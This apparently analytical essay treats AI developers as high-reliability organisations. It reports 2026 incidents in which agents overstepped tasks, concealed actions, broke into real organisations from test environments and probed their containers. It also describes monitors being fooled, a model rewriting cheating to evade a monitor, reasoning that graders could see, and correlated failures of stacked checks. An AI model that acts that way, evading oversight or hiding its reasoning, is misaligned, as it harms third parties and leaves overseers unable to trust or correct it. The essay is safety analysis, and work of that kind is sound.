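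METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. In 25 of them the agent overstepped its task and tried to conceal something, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR therefore thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case if the companies had applied it.

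Developers report incidents unevenly. Of the 44 cases, METR found 18 in its own tests. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the other two with METR anonymously. None of the public reports came from Google or Meta. Because the count depends partly on what companies publish, Anthropic's high number doesn't mean that its models behave worst. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

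Anthropic also let a METR researcher work inside the company for several weeks and act as a misbehaving agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes, as they could with a model that reasons in writing. Inviting an outsider to defeat a safeguard is what a high-reliability organization would do, and the test showed Anthropic specific weaknesses to fix.

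### One contractor and four developers

Irregular, a security firm, tests the hacking skills of several developers' models before release. In one type of exercise, a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In 2026, models from four developers reached the internet from Irregular's tests and broke into real organisations.

| Developer | What its models did | When the public learned of it |
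|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations, starting in April | 30 July, after the company searched its own records |
| OpenAI | Exploited a real website and used login details found along the way | By 7 August |
| Meta | Exploited a security flaw at another company | 5 August |
| Google | Broke into three companies in May, by guessing passwords or using exposed login details | 18 September, after questions from *The Wall Street Journal* |

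The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left it with access. One fictional target also shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude attacked the real site, took login details and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another run, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In a sixth run, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

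After the Hugging Face attack became public, the lesson spread quickly. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching 141,006 test runs, and on 27 July it told Irregular what it had found. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Irregular notified the other developers before the end of the month. By comparison, the crew at Three Mile Island had not received the warning from Davis-Besse after more than a year.

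Before July, the lesson had not reached other developers. Claude had broken into real systems by April, and Google's model Gemini did the same in May through the same security fault. Nobody sent a warning because nobody had noticed, including the two victims that Anthropic could reach at first.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why such failures are hard to see. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The firm typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests, and the logs of a hacking test are full of activity that would look alarming in any other setting.

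Rare faults like this are a good reason to pool records. Suppose the rate is exactly one in 10,000 and each of four developers runs 5,000 simulations. Each developer then has about a 39 per cent chance of having the fault in its own logs, while the chance that it appears in the pooled logs is about 86 per cent. Irregular was therefore better placed than any of its customers to find the problem, though it was also the shared component that exposed them all to it. But pooled logs help only if someone reads them properly. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec said that Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before selling testing services, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

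Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google at first kept its incidents private because they had done no damage, though it told the three companies and the federal authorities. The silence probably did little harm to other developers, since they already knew about the fault by August, but it hid how often the fault had led to a break-in. Irregular's own account gives no total either, and Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that an outside reader could not check anything in it. Britain's AI Security Institute had problems in its own tests that summer, but it named the models, counted the incidents and gave the times of detection in its report.

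Developers also differed in how they handled blame, which affects whether people report mistakes. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* quotes Meta's spokesperson attributing its incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Anthropic's approach is closer to the carriers' practice. It is also more useful, because a developer that blames its contractor has less reason to ask why it did not check the logs itself.

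Some lessons from these tests would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. ComplexDiscovery warns against treating the four cases as the same kind of escape. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, whereas at Irregular internet access was already open. Blocking that access would not have helped OpenAI, but reading the logs during tests would have helped both companies. Irregular responded by cutting off internet access for the models it tests, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

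### Safety before output

AI developers can lose ground to competitors by pausing, whereas an aircraft carrier on a peacetime exercise can cancel flights without losing anything to a rival. Anthropic made this pressure explicit in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The new version dropped a pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this change is serious, because a careful company that stops alone may lose its position to a less careful one. But the new rule makes safety depend on the company's lead over its competitors, and the Berkeley researchers saw nothing like that on the carriers.

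OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, still contains a firmer promise. If a model reaches the "Critical" level of risk, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's training pause that summer followed the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its Astra model might have reached that level in hacking.

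Anthropic also paused its riskier training that summer, although it had dropped its pledge. Written promises therefore do not reliably predict what these companies do when they are alarmed. The two pauses overlapped, so each company lost less ground than it would have by stopping alone. Neither pause shows what a developer would do if its main rival kept going.

Some people who have worked at OpenAI say it puts products first. Jan Leike, who led a safety team there until 2024 and later joined Anthropic, told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Leike left two years before the Hugging Face attack and California has yet to prove its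 case, so neither his criticism nor the lawsuit is strong evidence about OpenAI's decisions in 2026.

OpenAI fired three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissals, but if the fear is real it does harm either way, because frightened staff report fewer problems. On the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson, by contrast, a seaman who admitted losing a tool received a commendation.

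The *Financial Times* also reported that at the end of July, weeks after the attack, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this in an update to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026): "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." In both accounts, separate leaders now handle biological and cyber risks. OpenAI says these leaders all report to its head of safety.

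This arrangement puts the people who assess a risk closer to the engineers who can reduce it. It may also mean that nobody has a picture of all the risks together, which the Navy calls "having the bubble." But a central team did not guarantee that information would get through. The Preparedness team still existed in late June, when news of the agents' message board did not reach the leaders who needed it.

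However, both companies have given up some output for safety. Besides halting training, Anthropic reassigned about 150 engineers. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced models, and Sam Altman quickly endorsed one of his main proposals, which was to bring independent evaluators inside the companies. The reassignment is better evidence of this than the speeches, because it took engineers away from building products.

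### Experience that goes out of date

Anthropic ran its first hacking evaluation in February 2025, with 40 exercises. Seventeen months later it had more than 141,000 runs to search. If experience is measured by the number of attempts, a developer can therefore gain it much faster than an aircraft carrier's crew could.

A sailor who has learned to set the landing machinery can use that knowledge for years, but experience with one AI model may not carry over to the next. Anthropic's three incidents involved three models, and each responded differently to signs that its target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted early in its written reasoning that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The newest model stopped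 once it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic sees a hopeful pattern but warns that three cases are not a controlled comparison. Even if newer models do behave better, staff who had studied Opus 4.7 could not have known how the next two would respond.

Staff turnover does not by itself rule out high reliability. Aircraft carriers also lose people quickly, but the jobs aboard stay the same, while OpenAI's safety jobs have changed along with the people. Aleksander Mądry set up the Preparedness team and was its first head, but OpenAI moved him to another role the following year, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. A later head held the post for about five months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had also disbanded a seven-person team devoted to its mission and made the team's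 leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". By August 2026, both Achiam and the head of safety had left.

Aircraft carriers also keep experienced people free to watch others work. AI developers have been moving away from this condition because their agents produce code and training tasks faster than staff can review them. Anthropic's reassignment of 150 engineers suggests that a large developer can find extra people in an emergency, but a carrier has observers in place before anything goes wrong.

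### Outside watchers

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo studies whether models deceive their developers and now sells embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the argument is sound, because most of the agents in the attack ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

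Anthropic was the first to let independent evaluators in. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR staff have desks, company equipment and internal tools. They cannot see customers' data or privileged legal advice, and they generally cannot see the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can remove passages in a few categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much. METR's November findings on Anthropic's research showed that such cuts can matter a good deal.

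OpenAI's version is narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and has secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

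An assessor who could read those messages might have learned of the agents' message board in June. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but said the programme did not meet Altman's pledge.

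None of these evaluators can compel a company to act on a finding. In the White House accord of September 2026, leading AI companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord is voluntary. There are also very few evaluators. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, compiled the catalogue of 44 incidents, has staff inside Anthropic and will run two assessments at OpenAI. If METR tends to overlook something, Anthropic and OpenAI could both miss it, much as one fault at Irregular exposed four developers.

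Laws can compel more than pilot programmes can, because a company cannot withdraw from a law. Illinois has an audit law, and Fortune notes that the EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to adopt a policy like the Preparedness Framework, although adopting a policy does not ensure that a developer follows it. California's lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over internal documents, but only about events that have already happened. Regulators have overseen the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant throughout its working life, but no outside body yet has comparable authority over an AI company's training runs in progress.

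### What improvement would look like

Defenders of the high-reliability view can reasonably reply that the organisations they cite as examples also began badly. American naval aviation lost hundreds of aircraft a year in the early 1950s and became far safer over the following decades. The Navy was switching from propellers to jets at the time, so an organisation can evidently improve while its technology is changing. On this view, AI developers are where the Navy was in the early 1950s, and a bad summer is weak evidence about how reliable they could become.

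The comparison with the Navy is weaker because AI failures can go unnoticed. Nobody can overlook a crashed aircraft, so the Navy knew about nearly all its worst failures and could study each one, but Claude's first break-in at Irregular went unnoticed for about three months. To improve as the Navy did, AI developers would first have to get much better at finding their failures, which would probably raise the number of known incidents.

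A falling count of incidents would therefore be weak evidence of progress on its own. Developers would also need to publish how many runs they searched and how thoroughly, and keep the same definition of "incident" from year to year. Even then, the count could fall by chance. Anthropic found three separate incidents in its 141,006 runs. If the underlying rate did not change, a second search of the same size would find nothing about one time in 20. A convincing record would require several searches that find no incidents, covering several new models.

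Two other measures would be harder to improve through luck or by staying silent about incidents. The first is the time between a break-in and its discovery, which should fall from months to hours. The second is the share of incidents that developers find before a victim or a journalist does. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, while Anthropic found its own incidents before the victims came forward. Another sign of reliability would be that faults published by one developer do not recur at another. Irregular's customers will be able to provide some of that evidence when the firm reconnects its tests to the internet.

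## Do added safeguards prevent accidents or create them?

On an aircraft carrier, up to a dozen people listen while teams set the landing machinery, so a wrong setting reaches an aircraft only if all of them miss it. High-reliability writers count on this redundancy, the use of more than one part or person for the same job. AI developers follow the same principle when they add monitors, reviewers and automated graders. But Perrow warned that a backup is also another component that can interact with the others. Scott Sagan, who had sided with Perrow after studying the US military's nuclear weapons, later explained how a backup can make a system less safe.

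### How a backup can backfire

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) gave three reasons why adding guards at US nuclear plants could make them less secure. He was responding to experts who wanted more guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

One way added safeguards can create accidents is through common-cause failure. For example, guards who all depend on one radio network lose contact together if it fails. A guard secretly helping the attackers could sabotage the network, and each new guard increases the chance of hiring such a person.

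People may also rely on each other to act, which Sagan called social shirking. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, describes two fighter pilots over northern Iraq in 1994 who each had to confirm the identity of two helicopters. The second pilot had no clear view and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly. They shot down the helicopters, which belonged to the US Army, and killed 26 people.

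Sagan's third reason, overcompensation, is that people operate a system more boldly because it feels safer. Each joint in the space shuttle Challenger's boosters had a second rubber seal behind the first. Morton Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and recommended launching, writing that the second seal would hold if the first did not. The second seal made the managers more willing to launch but provided little protection, because the cold had stiffened both seals.

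*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three reasons why more guards can reduce security, including common-cause failure. A simulation can show that such effects are possible, but not how strong they are among real guards.

Social shirking is also hard to measure in AI development. At the software company where each reviewer's load doubled, people reviewed a smaller share of changes as AI review spread. Staff may have been relying on the AI tool, but overwork could explain the fall just as well.

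### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose three automated checks each miss 10 per cent of dangerous faults. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one check doesn't change the chance of a miss by another, the probability that all three miss a given fault is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

Engineers often allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), it is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of each part's failures that come from a shared cause and disable the whole group. The model treats the remaining failures as independent. If each of *n* checks misses a share *q* of faults, the probability that all of them miss is approximately:

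β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ

If each check misses 10 per cent of faults (*q* = 0.1) and 20 per cent of each check's misses have a shared cause, the probability that all three checks miss a fault is 0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)³ = 0.0205, or about 2.05 per cent. That is about twenty times the 0.1 per cent for independent checks.

| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, if β is 20% |
|---|---|---|
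| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

The second check is still well worth having, but the fourth barely reduces the risk, because the shared 2 per cent remains however many checks there are. Halving β would roughly halve the risk that remains with three checks.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares one safety technique that fails 1 per cent of the time with a stack of techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If ten such techniques were independent, they would all fail together once in ten billion times. If 20 per cent of each technique's failures came from a cause shared by all ten (a β of 20 per cent), they would all fail together about 2 per cent of the time, twice as often as the single technique.

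The model assumes that a shared cause always disables every check, but a real one might disable only two out of three. Its users also have to estimate β. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that safety engineers do this with a structured checklist. AI developers have much less experience of failures on which to base one. The formula also omits social shirking, overcompensation, and any damage that a check itself causes.

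The model also treats misses as chance events, although AI agents may search for whatever the checks overlook. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which staff had Mythos Preview rewrite examples of cheating to look less suspicious. Part of the company's training monitor had reliably caught the originals. After a single attempt, the monitor still caught every kind of cheating often enough to rate it a severe problem. When Mythos Preview could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40 per cent of the examples fell below that level. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard, because it does not train its models against the monitor.

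### How alike are different models' errors?

Many checks in an AI pipeline are themselves language models, so it matters how often two models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using another company's model as a check therefore does not guarantee that its mistakes will be independent.

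In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one sentence followed from the other or contradicted it. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula, 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), shows that nine votes with this correlation are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent.

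Kohli's figures also allow a rough estimate of β. Each model was wrong on about 32 per cent of the items, and all nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent, so about 16 per cent of a typical model's errors were shared by all nine. This estimate is close to the 20 per cent assumed above. It may be too high for other work, because the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed. Some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

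*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares two fast classifiers with ordinary language models at scoring work against written criteria, as automated graders do in reinforcement learning. The classifiers choose among fixed answers without writing an explanation. On the first classifier's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96 per cent of the time. On the second classifier's, they did so 86.5 per cent of the time. Independent errors would have matched about half the time. Sending the classifiers' doubtful cases to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

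A reviewer shares even more with the author when both are the same model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without a separate statement of what the code should do, such a reviewer can only compare the code with itself. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favour answers that resemble their own reasoning. Stronger models were less useful for checking their own answers and more useful for checking those of other model families. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding, since a strong reviewer can catch more errors overall even if other models would also miss the ones it overlooks.

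Self-review can still be useful. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested whether models could find flaws in their own work, using 89 pieces of AI-written code with mathematically proven security flaws. The models recognised 70 of the 89 as vulnerable, so they were able to spot most of the flaws but had not applied that knowledge while writing. Because every piece was vulnerable, the result does not show how often the models would raise false alarms about secure code.

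There is only limited evidence that having a different model review the work catches more errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that one model had written. One review by that model and one by a different model together caught 56.7 per cent of the errors, compared with 42.7 per cent for two reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, which may simply have been the better reviewer. The experiment was also small, and some of its records are incomplete.

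Combining several models' answers also adds a component that can fail. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three models read hazard statements from official web pages about chemicals and took a majority vote. On the harder pages, the best model made no errors in 70 runs, the middle one made 7 in 69 and the worst made 30 in 70, while the vote was wrong once in 70. Voting therefore protected the system against its worst model without improving on its best. The researchers calculated that if the program that counts the votes failed 5 per cent of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model. They used only nine chemicals, so the exact rates mean little.

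### A monitor that caused an outage

OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes how a new monitoring service disrupted all of the company's products, including ChatGPT, for more than four hours in December 2024. OpenAI's models ran on hundreds of clusters, or groups of machines. A set of servers called the control plane administered each cluster, and programs needed it to look up one another's addresses.

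To help make the company's systems more reliable, engineers installed a service to collect more detailed measurements of the control planes. The service made every machine in a cluster send requests to the cluster's control plane, and each request took more work in a larger cluster, so the total load grew roughly with the square of the cluster's size. The engineers tested the service on a cluster that was too small to reveal the problem. They also checked how much memory and processing power the service would use, but not how it would affect the control planes.

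Machines temporarily stored recently used addresses, so everything seemed to work as the service spread to more clusters. Alerts went off at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, three minutes before customers noticed anything, and engineers knew the cause by 3:16. But they could remove the service only through the control planes, which were too overloaded to respond. They had to shrink clusters, block some of the requests and add servers to regain access. The last cluster recovered at 7:38 p.m.

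OpenAI blamed several systems "failing simultaneously and interacting in unexpected ways", which is very close to Perrow's definition of a system accident. A monitor can easily cause such an accident because it has to connect to nearly everything it watches. But starting the rollout with one large cluster would probably have contained the damage, and OpenAI promised more cautious rollouts. The company's older alerts worked well, so the outage is a reason to test new monitors rather than do without them. OpenAI diagnosed the fault quickly, but this helped little because the fault had blocked the access needed to repair it. The company said it would build emergency access that did not depend on a healthy control plane.

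### When the reward could see the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and final answers alone. The text is good evidence only if training has not rewarded the model for how its reasoning looks. If a grader lowers the score when a model writes down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to keep cheating without writing the plan down.

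Anthropic (2025) stated in its report on Claude Opus 4.5 that it had continued to avoid training on models' written reasoning. Four months later, the *Alignment Risk Update* disclosed that in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning. The affected episodes involved office tasks, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

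Anthropic does not know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it may have improved the model's ability to keep secrets. In one test, models had to complete a hidden task without revealing it. Among attempts with long written reasoning, the success rate rose from about zero for earlier models to 3.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was also much more capable in general, so the rise is weak evidence that the error had this effect.

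A grader that scores results and a monitor that reads reasoning should fail for different reasons. But if the grader's scores can shape the reasoning, a model that learns to score well with the grader may also learn to produce reasoning that passes the monitor, and both safeguards could then fail from a common cause. Anthropic also trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones, which could pass on a habit of concealment.

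Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means "chain of thought", the written reasoning) points out that this was at least the second such error at the company. An earlier one had affected less than 0.01 per cent of the samples for Opus 4.6. Redwood thinks that inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have exposed the larger error. If 8 per cent of examples are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include none is about one in 4,000 (0.92¹⁰⁰). The same inspection would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of catching the smaller error. Redwood adds that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on written reasoning, so staff may have taken less care over it than over other safeguards.

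OpenAI made a similar mistake and found it with an extra safeguard, an automated detector that searched its past training runs for graders that could see the models' reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely agrees with OpenAI that serious harm was unlikely. OpenAI's measure of how well monitors could read its models stayed about the same, but the reviewer notes that it could miss a rare change, such as a model no longer mentioning a dangerous goal that it used to mention in one attempt out of a thousand.

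### When one more check is worth having

None of this means that developers should have fewer safeguards. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn replied that Sagan's arguments call for careful thought about the number of guards but do not rule out a substantial benefit from extra guards. Bunn notes that Sagan acknowledges this. The attack on Hugging Face also grew while a safeguard was missing, since OpenAI did not monitor its evaluation system by default.

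Checks help most when they work in different ways. A program that blocks network traffic does not share a language model's blind spots, and a test that runs the code can fail even when the code looks right to every reviewer. Designers of automated cars likewise combine sensors that work on different physical principles, though *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that this reduces common causes of failure without eliminating them. Fog, for example, can impair both a camera and a laser scanner.

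Suppose a pipeline produces *N* dangerous faults a year and the existing checks miss a share *m* of them. A new check catches a share *c* of those missed faults, but causes *a* accidents of its own. After it arrives, people may work more boldly, so that *N* rises to *N*′, or check less carefully, so that *m* rises to *m*′. If all these accidents are equally serious, the new check is a net gain when:

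*N*′*m*′(1 − *c*) + *a* < *Nm*

A new check improves safety only if the faults that it alone catches outnumber the accidents it causes plus the extra faults that get through because people rely on it.

With 1,000 faults a year and the three checks from the earlier example, about 20.5 faults get through. A fourth check of the same kind would catch only 2.3 per cent of these. Even if the check itself caused no accidents, about 2.4 per cent more faults a year would cancel its benefit. A check of a different kind that caught half of the remaining faults would be worth having unless the number of faults doubled.

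A check's overall detection rate is therefore the wrong measure of what it adds, since other checks might have caught most of the same faults anyway. Anthropic estimates that its automated code reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. That figure is more useful because those bugs had got past the checks in place at the time. To judge the reviewer fully, Anthropic would also need to know how many faults the reviewer has introduced and whether engineers now read code less closely because of it.

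## Design choices that add slack or reduce complexity

Besides adding checks, a developer can redesign the pipeline itself by putting more time between its stages or removing connections between its parts. Perrow favoured this kind of redesign, even though it reduces efficiency. Anthropic and OpenAI have announced many such changes since August 2026, but most are too recent to have a track record.

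### Hold points between stages

Hold points loosen the coupling by making a process wait. Their main cost is time.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets two hold points for a model, a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before its release to customers. The company says its new requirements slow down releases. They do not slow the work within a stage, so reinforcement learning can still go from attempts to scores to adjustments without a break.

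Anthropic put a hold point before pretraining, the first large stage, by moving its start for the company's next model from November 2026 to January 2027. It wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Smaller research projects continue, and the company says it will wait longer if the improvements aren't ready, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. If so, the delay is better evidence of slack than the summer's pauses, which began after models had reached outside systems.

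Outsiders can't verify the dates because nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, as Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. Its author still believes the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share-sale filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

Hold points can make faults harder to trace if they release changes in batches. If agents finish 50 code changes a day and the hold point releases them every two weeks, 700 changes go through together. A developer can avoid this by holding each change separately for two weeks. A hold can also delay a repair, so urgent fixes need a faster route, and people in a hurry will be tempted to send other work through it.

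### Written safety cases

The value of a hold point depends on the quality of its check. In other hazardous industries, the check is often a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

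The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases call for both people and agents to check the training tasks for flaws. Staff should also use checkpoints from frontier runs to look for gaps in the containers, and track whether the model recognises that it is being tested. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. The managers in charge of the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

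The individual veto is stronger than the process in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, where a safety group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject. With the veto, one reviewer who found a serious flaw could stop a run. All the reviewers could still miss the flaw if each assumed that another had read the details, and they all work for the company that wants the model.

A safety case can improve people's limited understanding of the pipeline, although it doesn't remove any connections. Its writers have to state what they believe, which lets colleagues contradict them. Before OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, a safety case would probably have had to claim that the agents could not communicate. Staff who had seen the message board in May could have corrected that claim if someone had shown it to them.

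However, the writers can argue only about hazards they have thought of, so they could still miss a system accident. A long document may also make managers more confident than the evidence justifies. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, whereas the attack on Hugging Face came out of an evaluation. OpenAI's November reviews partly close that gap, because the company counts testing as part of the research stage.

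Anthropic's nearest equivalent is narrower. Mathur reports that the company assesses how major algorithmic advances affect safety, and how easily people can monitor the result, before using those advances in training. Amodei also wants a law requiring risk assessments before a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that reaches certain levels of dangerous capability. The company said it was extending these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. DeepMind's reviews are tied to how people use a model, while OpenAI's proposal would apply during training.

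### Small releases and fewer agents

In a staged release, a new version goes to a small share of users or machines first. With automatic rollback, a program compares the new version with the old one and restores the old one if errors exceed a set limit. Perrow's tightly coupled systems lack buffers and substitutes. The staged release adds a buffer by limiting how far a fault spreads at first, and the old version serves as a substitute. The developer has to keep the old version ready, and every release takes longer.

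How long the first stage should last depends on how rare the fault is. A fault that affects a share *p* of requests has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in about 3/*p* requests. If it affects one request in 10,000, the stage needs about 30,000 requests. In a stage of 1,000 requests, the chance would be less than 10 per cent.

Running two versions at once can mislead the people looking for a fault, as the mixture of good and bad files did at Cloudflare. A rollback program also reacts only to what it measures, so it might well have kept OpenAI's sycophantic update, because the early signals from users were good.

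AI companies normally release products in stages. Anthropic is now lengthening one stage by pausing the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei described the resulting delays as costly.

Limiting how many agents run at once gives the people who watch them more spare attention. It also reduces the number of ways agents can affect one another, since halving the number of agents leaves only about a quarter as many pairs. If each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of escaping, cutting a group from 10,000 agents to 500 lowers the chance of at least one escape from 63 to about 5 per cent. But running twenty groups of 500 one after another carries the same total risk as running 10,000 agents together, unless staff examine each group's work before starting the next.

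Limiting the number of agents slows the work, and a developer might compensate by letting each agent run longer, which could cancel the benefit. OpenAI found that agents with more time in the July tests were more likely to probe their containers and join the message board. The company's published plans rely more on isolating and monitoring agents than on limiting their number.

### A wait before a model helps build its successor

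Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would try waiting 14 days after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. The rule covers the model's code and experiments as well as any training data it might write. The wait loosens the feedback loop between one model and the next and gives researchers time to study the new model.

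Waiting means going two weeks without the best model's help, in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Mynavi News reports that Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days after a large advance, with a regulator able to extend the period. A shared rule would reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting, at least among the companies it covered.

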